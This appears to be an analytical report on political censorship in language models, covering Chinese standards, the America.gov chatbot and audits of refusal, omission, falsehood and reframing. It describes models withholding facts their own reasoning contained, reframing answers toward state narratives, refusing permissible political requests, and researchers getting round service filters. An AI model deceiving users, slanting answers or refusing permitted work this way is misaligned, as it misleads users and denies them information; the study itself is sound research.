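The update schedules that TC260 added in February 2024 may matter more than any of these deletions, because they require companies to keep revising the lists that define the 31 risks in practice. In CSET's translation, the 2025 standard ties these revisions to "actual cybersecurity requirements", and the duties of a provider's monitoring staff include keeping up with national policy.

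Suppose a retired official publicly accuses a senior leader of corruption, and the authorities let companies know that the matter is sensitive. The rule could then change as follows:

1. Within a week, a provider adds the official's name and some nicknames to its keyword library.
2. The service starts to block questions that contain them, although the model itself hasn't changed.
3. Within a month, the provider adds questions about the accusation to its test bank, with criteria for an acceptable answer.
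4. If the current model fails those questions, the provider fine-tunes it on approved answers.
5. When the provider collects data for its next model, it uses the new keywords to filter out articles about the case.

By the end, the topic is off limits in the filter, the model and the training data, but the wording of the standard has not changed since the provider first complied with it. Its prohibition on "harming the national image" was already broad enough to cover the accusation.

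If a provider replaced a random tenth of its 2,000-question test bank every month, only about 28 percent of the original questions would remain after a year (0.9^12). Scores of 90 percent in January and December would then come from largely different tests. The standard sets how often the bank must be updated but not how much of it must change, so a cautious provider could revise heavily while a complacent one added a single question.

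Frequent revision helps providers keep up with evasive spellings and new frauds. But a provider can use the same procedure to block a new scam or a new political scandal, and the public sees neither list. Timing can give outsiders a clue to whether a change was made in the filter or the model, since a filter can change overnight but the model's weights change only with a new version. Anyone who has kept an older copy of an open-weight model can also ask it the same question and compare the answers.

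### A memorandum with an end date

OMB's memorandum on the Unbiased AI Principles, issued in December 2025, will expire in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

Vendors would keep their obligations if the guidance expired. Executive Order 14319 has no end date, GSA's contract clause would remain, and signed contracts would keep their terms until the parties changed them. But agencies would lose the common instructions on which documents to request from a vendor and how to handle violations, and each might then interpret "ideological dogmas" in its own way. Enforcement could become less uniform without decreasing overall.

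An end date at least means officials must reconsider a rule written for the models of 2025. The Production Code had no end date, and the studios took more than 20 years to make their first major revision. The protection is modest, since OMB can renew the memorandum unchanged, and a president can revoke or replace the executive order at any time.

### America.gov

The US government's chatbot changed much faster than any of these texts. President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single place to find federal information and services. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. On its first day it contradicted several of his claims. According to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press report, the chatbot answered that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the 2020 election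 result, that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that human emissions cause most recent warming.

The chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When the Associated Press asked again about the 2020 election, the chatbot said it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies, both matters of public record.

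The refusals were inconsistent. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports that on the morning of 30 September the chatbot told her it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". When a colleague in Arkansas asked who had won the 2020 election, it said Biden had. By the time her article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was giving Lotz direct answers again. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in the Straits Times, adds that on the day the chatbot refused a question about election fraud, it still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

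The cause is unknown. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information, and GSA did not immediately answer questions about the chatbot's guardrails. The experts Lotz consulted suggested several explanations:

- Someone may have changed the system prompt or another guardrail. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation foundation, said guardrails could be aligning the answers with what the president or his party wants.
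- The question may lie close to the model's limit for what is "too political", so that chance decides whether it answers.
- Gemini and Grok may treat the question differently.
- The site may have repeated stored answers, which it can keep for up to two hours.

Retraining is very unlikely to explain the change, because retraining a large model takes much longer than a speech. Chance is more plausible than it may seem. If the chatbot refused the election question half the time, a reporter who asked once on each of the two days would have a one in four chance of getting an answer and then a refusal. The chance of three news organisations all seeing that sequence would be one in 64, if their results were independent. Those odds overstate the evidence for a deliberate change, because stored answers can give several users the same reply, and reporters who saw no change had less to write about.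 Still, a new instruction that someone later softened or withdrew would fit the pattern well, and stored answers would explain some of the inconsistency.

If officials did change the instructions, they amended a code that the public has never seen. The Unbiased AI Principles stayed the same throughout, although the truthfulness they require is hard to reconcile with declining to say who won an election.

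Grok presented a similar puzzle in May 2025, when it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI announced that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could see later changes. The government could publish America.gov's prompts before it releases the next version, due in early 2027, which will also let people complete applications for services such as Medicare. Without published prompts, testers could ask the election question several hundred times over a few days and record when each answer arrived. A new instruction would probably produce a sudden jump in refusals, while chance would produce a steady mix of answers and refusals.

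## Censorship in model answers, and how audits measure it

Asking America.gov about the 2020 election several hundred times would establish how often it refuses, but not whether the refusals are censorship. A chatbot can fail to answer a political question for many reasons, and a government's wishes are only one of them. Political censorship in an answer involves three things:

- The answer withholds or distorts information about politics.
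- The model could have given that information accurately.
- It fails to do so because a government's rule or pressure led the company to prevent it.

The last condition comes from Pan and Xu's definition in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, use the term "censorship" more loosely and don't require the restriction to be deliberate, because outsiders can rarely establish a company's intentions. An audit can measure what an answer leaves out and can often test what the model knows, but showing why something was left out takes other evidence. A refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show how often a model's answers are censored.

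In a safety refusal, a model declines a request because the answer could help someone do harm, as bomb-making instructions would. Testers can check whether a refusal is of this kind by changing the politics of the request while keeping the danger constant. If a model writes a limerick mocking one country's king but won't mock another's, danger in the limerick itself is unlikely to be the reason. The model could still be protecting the user from prosecution, since mocking the king of Thailand is a crime there.

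A small model that can't identify a little-known dissident probably lacks the information. A tester can check this by asking about the same person indirectly or in another language. If a model includes Liu Xiaobo in a list of Nobel Peace Prize winners but answers "I don't know" when asked directly who he is, a lack of information doesn't explain that answer.

Ordinary errors should turn up on all kinds of subjects and favour no one. If a model is as unreliable about Chinese floods as about Chinese protests, its errors are probably ordinary. Errors need another explanation if they cluster on subjects a government suppresses and mostly favour that government.

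### One question, four evasions

Liu Xiaobo was a Chinese writer who helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. A court sentenced him to 11 years in prison in 2009 for inciting subversion. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died of cancer in 2017, before his sentence ended. A model can avoid telling a user this in at least four ways:

| Form | Answer to "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" |
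|---|---|
| Refusal | I am sorry, I cannot answer that question. |
| Omission | He was a literary critic, born in Changchun in 1955, who taught at Beijing Normal University. |
| Falsehood | He was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. |
| Reframing | He was a criminal whom a Chinese court sentenced according to law, and the Nobel committee interfered in China's internal affairs by honouring him. |

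Noels and colleagues received the refusal from DeepSeek, and Pan and Xu received the false claim about a Japanese scientist from a Chinese model they don't name. The other two answers are invented illustrations, and the reframing follows what the Chinese government said in 2010.

The refusal is easy for a user to notice, but the omission is harder because everything in the answer is true. The falsehood is easy to check but hard to attribute to censorship, since a model trained on little text about Liu might also produce a made-up career for him. Reframing can mislead with few false statements, because a Chinese court did convict him.

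The forms of censorship also overlap, as when a false answer defends the government. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that when researchers asked one of DeepSeek's models about detention camps for Uyghurs, it said there was no evidence that the camps existed.

### Counting refusals

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events that censors had suppressed on Chinese social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Thirty covered less sensitive subjects, such as regulations and top leaders, and served as a control. Most of the models answered each question in 100 separate conversations.

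When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. On the 30 less sensitive questions the difference was much smaller.

Newer models have replaced all nine. Seven date from 2023, and the other two, from DeepSeek and OpenAI, were current in early 2025. The percentages are therefore useful for studying how censorship works but not for predicting what a Chinese chatbot will refuse now.

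Noels and colleagues ran a broader audit. They asked 14 models to "Tell me about" 2,371 political figures, using the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3 percent of the 156,486 answers were refusals, but these varied with where the person was from. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often about people born in China. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often about people born in Russia, and more often in Russian than in most other languages. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. These models, too, are now out of date.

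Automatic grading can exaggerate measured refusal rates. When researchers asked Gemini about Michael Collins, it replied that two well-known people had that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. The grading model marked this sensible reply as a refusal.

Refusals still occur in newer Chinese models. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to evaluate Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, and to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989. Each response suggested changing the subject. Kimi K3 gave a direct and detailed evaluation of Donald Trump, so a general policy against judging politicians can't explain the refusal to evaluate Xi. But HRIC describes only a few questions, and the responses don't show whether the refusals came from the model or from Moonshot's filter.

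In November 2025, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate political refusals from safety refusals by rewriting the prompts. They began with 3,600 blunt political prompts. Half came from tweets that the platform X had removed or withheld in five countries, and half from questions that are sensitive in China, which the researchers adapted to other countries. For each prompt, GPT-4o then extracted the topics and inserted them into a mild question that began "Can you answer questions about". Refusals fell in all seven models:

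| Model | Original prompts refused | Rewritten prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 70B, distilled from DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |

The last result is unreliable because 87 percent of that model's replies to the rewritten questions were irrelevant or nonsensical and didn't count towards the rate.

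Yadav and colleagues interpret their results in two incompatible ways. In the introduction, they treat a fall in refusals after prompts are rewritten as a sign of political censorship, but in their main measure they count the remaining refusals as censorship. Neither interpretation is reliable, because the rewriting removed more than the prompts' political content. For example, a demand for an argument that some minority should leave the country would become an offer to discuss minorities. A model might refuse the first and accept the second because of the politics, or because only the first could do harm. A better test would change one thing at a time, such as the country.

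### Finding omissions and falsehoods

To count omissions, a tester first has to decide what a complete answer contains. Noels and colleagues based this on the models' own answers. If at least 80 percent of the models that described a politician mentioned that he had committed a certain crime, the researchers counted leaving it out as an omission. They did the same for human rights and for the United Nations' development goals.

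The method works poorly for China. Only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures had a crime that enough models agreed on, so a single omission could change a model's omission rate by 11 percentage points. Most of the 14 models were Western, so the consensus was largely Western, and models that write short answers omit more in general. Baidu's model rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted information about them. This would fit a company that preferred omission to refusal, but nine people and short answers are weak evidence of such a preference.

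In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used a better standard of comparison, the model's own reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In early 2025 they asked it, in Chinese, to comment on 646 subjects, each of which had led the Chinese authorities to suppress at least one article. R1 answered on all but 12. On another 72, or 11 percent of the total, the reasoning used words from the question but the final answer used none of them.

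The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and asked it to write the answer. V3's answers often contained words such as "transparency", "objective" and "government" that R1's own answers had left out.

This comparison largely rules out ignorance as the reason for an omission, because R1 had already discussed the subject in its reasoning. But a keyword count can record a paraphrase as an omission, and the control group was weak. It had only 20 subjects, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II and "Florida Man", and none concerned China. R1 kept at least one keyword in each of the 20 answers. Even if it dropped every keyword in 11 percent of answers regardless of subject, that result would have about a one in ten chance of occurring.

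The 37 Chinese subjects in technology, science, the environment and rural life are a better comparison, because R1 showed no detectable suppression on any of them. But Qiu and colleagues didn't choose them as controls in advance, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Pan and Xu measured falsehood by counting answers that conveyed none of the key facts. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models they checked. BaiChuan and ChatGLM scored about 8 percent, within the American range. The category is broader than falsehood because it also includes answers that omit or reframe facts. One model, asked about internet censorship in China, didn't mention the central fact, the filtering system known as the Great Firewall, and replied that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law".

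### Measuring reframing

Searching answers for phrases such as "I cannot" will miss nearly all reframing. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, found that such a search caught 73 percent of refusals but under 5 percent of reframed answers.

One audit tested nine open-weight models that accept images as well as text, seven of them Chinese. The main test used 200 images on politically sensitive themes, 45 of which were officially acceptable, such as the standard portrait of Mao Zedong. The models described the images in Chinese and in English. A smaller test named the subject instead of showing it. Two other AI models graded all 21,708 answers for refusal and, separately, for whether they advanced the Chinese government's account. One answer reframed a column of tanks in central Beijing as a "military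 parade" that conveyed national pride.

Four of the models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen:

| Model | Refused | Reframed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The Chinese models reframed 18.4 percent of the time on the sensitive images and 3.5 percent on the acceptable ones, compared with 5.9 and 0.4 percent for the two foreign models. Across all nine models, reframing was nearly three times as common in Chinese as in English. It was more common when the researchers named a subject (36.5 percent) than when they showed a picture of it (9.8 percent), perhaps because the models often failed to recognise it.

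Reframing is partly a matter of judgment, and the three human experts who checked a sample often disagreed about it. They supported 86 percent of the main grader's findings of reframing, but the grader flagged only 44 percent of the cases that most of them identified. If the sample is typical, the true rates are about twice the published ones (0.86/0.44 ≈ 1.95). The measured gap between Chinese and foreign models also depends on the grader. Reframing was 3.2 times as common in Chinese models according to the main grader, but only 1.6 times as common according to the other.

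The trend across the Qwen generations is striking but rests on only four models. Four numbers can come in 24 orders, so a steady rise would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. Each generation also differs from the last in ways unrelated to politics. The newest model is larger than the oldest, has a different design and writes answers about four times as long, which leaves more room for slanted sentences. It may also recognise more of the pictures, and a model can't reframe a detention camp it doesn't recognise. People who use these small models now get more reframing and fewer refusals, but it isn't clear how much of this comes from changes in political training.

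Larger Chinese models also reframe, even when the question isn't about China. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four of them 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities. When the question was how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. Claude graded how far each answer had drifted towards China. These are the shares of answers on the ten most sensitive topics in which material about China displaced much or all of what the user had asked for:

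| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |

Qwen did better in Chinese than the other three, although a smaller model from the same family did worst on reframing in the image tests. The audits measured different things. CEIAS counted how often models brought China into answers about other countries, while Yang and colleagues counted how often they gave official accounts of Chinese subjects. Qwen could also be evasive about Taiwan. When CEIAS asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first stated that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China".

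CEIAS asked each question once in each language, through a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may have added their own instructions or used modified models. But the Estonian foreign intelligence service saw similar behaviour in its own tests of DeepSeek. When asked about the killing of Ukrainian civilians in Bucha, DeepSeek was vague and added that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue", according to underreportedchina's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*.

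The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI scores a model by the average share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that its answers agree with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives Moonshot's model, released in November 2025, about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English, with very low scores in Spanish and Arabic. Its score in Chinese was similar to that of an updated DeepSeek R1, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that an earlier CAISI evaluation, which used fewer questions, found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Party narratives four times as often as American models did.

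CAISI has an interest in the result, because the department it belongs to also promotes American AI. CAISI's score also measures only agreement with one government. A refusal contains none of that government's talking points, so a model that refused every question might look uncensored.

### American models and foreign leaders

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested ten models with requests that differed only in the country they concerned. It asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the leaders and institutions of ten places: five that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board made the requests in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply, and switched off the hosting companies' optional filters.

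On average the models refused 14 percent of the requests about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
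| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer every time the Board asked for one against Donald Trump or King Charles, but never wrote one against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Some of its refusals cited a rule against targeting any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro, asked for a flyer about the Thai king, responded that it could not violate the law against insulting him. These explanations are poor evidence of why the models refused, because a model can produce a plausible reason without access to how training shaped its behaviour.

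The models didn't protect every leader of a restrictive country. Llama refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi, but both Llama and Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five about President Erdoğan, even though Turkey prosecutes people for insulting him. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other permissive places. If the models were simply applying each country's law, they would have protected Erdoğan more and Taiwan's leaders less.

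The difference also appeared only in flyers and limericks. When the Board asked for yes-or-no opinions on the same authorities, the models refused 41 percent of the time for both groups of countries. They may have learned to be careful about protests in dangerous places rather than to shield certain governments. Among the answers that advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57 percent came with reasoning that mentioned risk. Concern for safety would be reasonable for a user in Bangkok, but the requests came from Australia.

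The Associated Press emailed several AI companies for their responses to the study, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026). Singh's Reuters report, *Meta Oversight Board finds top AI models less likely to criticize repressive regimes* (2026), includes no reply from any of them. The Board quotes policies that some of the companies had already published. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, which is hard to reconcile with a 43-point gap. xAI says it aims to "maximize" users' control, and its Grok model refused none of the flyers or limericks.

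### From a gap to its cause

Pan and Xu conclude that government rules may be an important cause of the refusals they found. They stress that their study can't prove it. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics more often than foreign models do.
2. The gap is much smaller on less sensitive subjects.
3. Differences in training data, customers or technical ability would produce a similar gap on every subject.
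4. So something specific to sensitive subjects causes much of the gap.
5. Chinese rules require companies to restrict those subjects.
6. So the rules are probably a cause.

The gap is well established for the models Pan and Xu tested, but it may not hold for newer ones. In the image tests, Chinese models refused only slightly more often than foreign ones. The difference in reframing was larger, but it was not statistically significant after Yang and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

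There is good evidence that the gap shrinks on less sensitive subjects, since it shrank for both Pan and Xu's questions and the images. But Pan and Xu checked their control subjects by confirming that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information about them. Chinese websites can also discuss these subjects, so Chinese training text would contain more about them.

Censors remove sensitive subjects in particular from the Chinese internet, which weakens the assumption that differences in training data would affect every subject equally. A model trained on what remains could do badly on those subjects and well on others, even if its developer had no political instructions. American models may show a mild form of this. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers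 more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

Pan and Xu answer that switching language changed a model's refusal rate much less than switching from a foreign model to a Chinese one. That is a good reply for refusals. Another is that a model trained on little text about a dissident would normally guess or admit that it didn't know, not suggest changing the subject. Pan and Xu's reply is less convincing for reframing, where language matters much more. GLM-5's reframing rate in the CEIAS test rose from 8 to 62 percent when the questions were in Chinese.

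Companies can also have commercial reasons to avoid particular sensitive subjects. A Chinese company might avoid criticising the Party because patriotic customers would complain, even if no official would.

The best evidence that the rules matter comes from official documents rather than refusal rates. Pan and Xu quote a government report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, which found that the company 360 and another firm had become more accurate at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content" and that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources. The companies made these changes under pressure from a regulator, but the report doesn't show how the changes affected any particular answer.

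The release dates offer a little more support. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the four Chinese models, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. But it also came out of a university, which may explain its lower refusal rate just as well.

A model's higher refusal rate on requests about restrictive countries is not enough to infer that it follows a government rule. In the Oversight Board's results, Llama 4 Maverick refused requests about restrictive countries 30 points more often than requests about permissive ones, and DeepSeek-R1 refused them 26 points more often. Chinese officials must approve DeepSeek's public services in China, but Llama showed a similar gap even though no government with a law against insulting its leaders has to approve it.

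Chinese rules very likely cause some of the refusals in Chinese models, because the rules require models to refuse, officials test whether they do, and the models refuse most on the subjects the rules cover. No audit has established what share of refusals the rules cause. Researchers could estimate it by comparing a model registered in China with a version the same company trained only for foreign customers, or by reading the guidelines the company's annotators followed.

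### Could the limit on refusals explain reframing?

China's national standard limits refusals to 5 percent and separately tests answers for forbidden content. An answer in the government's terms avoids a refusal and also passes the second test, which gives companies a reason to prefer reframing. The limit may explain some of the shift from refusal to reframing.

This is only a hypothesis. None of the audits tested it, and Yang and colleagues don't mention the limit when they discuss the shift in Qwen's answers. The dates also count against it, because the Chinese authorities published the 5 percent limit in February 2024, six months before Alibaba released the oldest of the four Qwen models. A limit that stayed the same can't by itself explain why reframing later rose from 4.8 to 33 percent. Companies may have needed time to adapt, or officials may have begun to enforce the limit more strictly,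 but there is no direct evidence of either.

Reframing may have other causes. Companies have a commercial reason to reduce refusals, whatever the rules require. The Communist Party has long tried to guide public opinion as well as block unwelcome content. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* identifies this policy, which it calls "information guidance", in the behaviour of Chinese models. A company that followed the policy would prefer reframing even if it could refuse as often as it liked.

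Researchers could test the hypothesis because old open-weight models remain available. They could ask successive Chinese models ordinary political questions, which a model should answer under the standard, and openly subversive ones, which it must refuse. If the limit is responsible, refusals should fall on the ordinary questions and stay high on the subversive ones. Asking successive American models the same questions would show how much of the fall is part of a general trend.

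## Whether the censorship sits in the data, the model or the filter

Comparing successive models could show when refusals gave way to reframing, but not which part of the system produces a particular evasion. There are three main candidates:

- **Data:** the text used in pretraining lacked the facts, or mostly gave the government's account of them.
- **Post-training:** the model learned the facts in pretraining, and later training taught it to withhold them.
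- **Filter:** the model gave the facts or would have given them, but software around it blocked the text.

Where the censorship sits affects what anyone can do about it. Users can avoid a filter by running a downloaded copy of the model, but that copy keeps any behaviour learned in post-training. Slanted data can also influence models from companies that China does not regulate.

Missing facts and slanted facts need different tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse AI safety methods, points out that a model can't supply information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the conversation provides it. If the data were only slanted, the model has learned both accounts but assigns the official one a higher probability, so it might occasionally give the other.

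### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Data | Post-training | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in another language | The answer follows what people have published in that language | The evasion is strongest in the languages the developer trained on | The result depends on which languages the filter covers |
| Run the downloaded weights | The evasion remains | The evasion remains | The evasion disappears |
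| Read the model's reasoning | The facts are missing, or the official account appears as true | The facts appear and the answer omits them, or the reasoning is empty | The reasoning and answer may be complete before the service removes them |

Changing the prompt's language is the weakest test because all three explanations allow for different answers in different languages. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the user when asked the same questions in Chinese. Either Chinese training text or post-training that concentrated on Chinese could cause that.

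Running a model's weights privately is a much better test than querying the provider's service, because it removes the provider's filter. If the censorship then disappears, the filter is the likely cause, although the service may also have used a hidden system prompt or a different version of the model.

Visible reasoning is useful mainly when it contains facts missing from the answer, since the model then evidently had them. Their absence from the reasoning proves little. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's safety training for R1 scored the whole response, including the reasoning, so R1 could have learned to leave facts out of both the reasoning and the answer.

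### State media in the training data

The best evidence on training data comes from *State media control influences large language models* (2026), the *Nature* paper behind Osmonbekov's report in Fortune. Waight, Yang and colleagues collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and another 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They looked for long stretches of the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models.

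Of the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, more than 3.1 million (1.64 percent) overlapped heavily with these articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

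Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested American models for memorised phrases. They gave five models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model trained on very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on up to 64,000 documents of a single kind: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every copy the same English-language post-training.

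After the model was trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answers nearly 80 percent of the time. Training on the other two collections also made answers more favourable, but by less. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles replied that "China is a democratic country", while the copy trained on web pages still called it autocratic.

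The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese, less strongly to Korean, and also to English. Japanese and Korean writing overlap with Chinese to different degrees. Commercial models showed a similar difference between languages. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent for questions about other subjects. With language models as judges, the figures were 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, although the last two judged their own answers. These are older models, but the researchers repeated the test with models current in 2026, and every one still favoured Chinese leaders and institutions more in Chinese.

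The researchers also looked beyond China, examining 37 countries that are home to most of the world's speakers of their national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable to its government the models' answers in its own language tended to be.

State media in training data is therefore a cause of slanted answers, including in American models. Osmonbekov rightly adds that the study doesn't show Beijing deliberately manipulated those models. The size of the effect in a commercial model is also hard to estimate, because Llama was trained on the scripted articles at the end of its pretraining, when text probably has more influence. Some of the language difference may also come from Chinese authors who praise their country without prompting from the state.

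The experiment measured favourable answers, so it is good evidence about reframing but not about refusals. Training a model on a lot of praise for the Communist Party may make it repeat that praise, but wouldn't obviously make it reply that it can't answer.

The difference between Chinese and American models also seems too large for training data alone to explain. When Waight and colleagues compared Chinese-language answers from DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-4o, R1's answer was more favourable to China for 99 percent of the questions. DeepSeek may have trained on more state media than OpenAI did, which could explain part of the difference.

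### Blocking in live services

Filters are easier to observe because a service sometimes sends text to the user's browser and then hides it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues used this to study five services in March 2025 for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference. Their software typed 80 sensitive questions into each service in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and decrypted everything the service sent back.

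| Service | Blocked at least once, out of 240 versions of the questions | Stage of most blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output (79%) |
| Kimi | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 | Input (89%) |

An input block stops the question before the service searches the web or starts an answer. Baidu, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some questions around the search stage, before any of the answer arrived. An output block removes or cuts off an answer that the service has already begun to send.

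Output blocks are the clearest evidence for a filter, because the researchers could read the blocked answers. When they asked Qwen who China's leader was, the network traffic contained a full answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed a warning about inappropriate content. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the hidden answers were on average almost as long as normal ones, so neither missing data nor post-training had stopped the models from answering.

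With an input block, nobody can tell what the model would have said. It could have answered fully, refused or given the government's account.

Asking the same question repeatedly helps to distinguish input blocks from output blocks. On every service except Baidu, input blocks occurred in all five attempts. Of the 349 question versions that met an output block, only 29 met one every time, because the model words each answer differently and only some wordings trigger the filter. An occasional refusal could also come from the model itself, so identifying the cause still requires inspecting the traffic.

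The filters also varied by language. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked the same questions at input in simplified and traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two English questions about disputed sovereignty that it usually answered in Chinese. A researcher who saw only the final answers might have looked to the training data to explain a difference that a filter caused.

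The researchers found ways around all the filters. The models then gave relevant, though not necessarily accurate, answers to the questions whose answers the output filters had blocked. The model itself can also evade a question. When asked five times about Qin Gang, the foreign minister whom China removed in 2023, Qwen once called his removal a normal rotation of officials. The other four times, it said that he had been dismissed and mentioned reports of an affair.

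### Censorship in the weights

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the censorship that remains when users download DeepSeek's R1. They collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and that three American models had not flagged as harmful. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97 percent of them and a stock refusal to the rest. The reasoning section was empty in both cases. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found the same "thought suppression" in a smaller version of R1, which was more likely to refuse when the reasoning was empty.

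DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V3 and R1 from the same pretrained model, but V3 censored only 13.4 percent of the questions that R1 had censored. The pretraining data can't explain that difference, so it probably came from post-training.

The size of the gap between R1 and V3 is less certain, because the researchers had picked questions that R1 evaded. But R1 also censored most of a new set of 2,880 questions on 96 sensitive topics, and on 86 of those topics it censored more than 90 percent of the questions. V3 wasn't tested on the new set, so the exact difference between the models on unselected questions is unknown.

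The differences between languages also fit post-training better than state media as the main cause of the censorship. When Naseh and colleagues translated the original questions, R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. The English figure is 100 percent by design, so it can't be compared directly with the rest. But if Chinese state media were the main cause, the censorship would probably be much weaker in English than in Chinese. The results are easier to explain if DeepSeek trained R1 to censor mainly in English and Chinese, and the training carried over partly to other languages.

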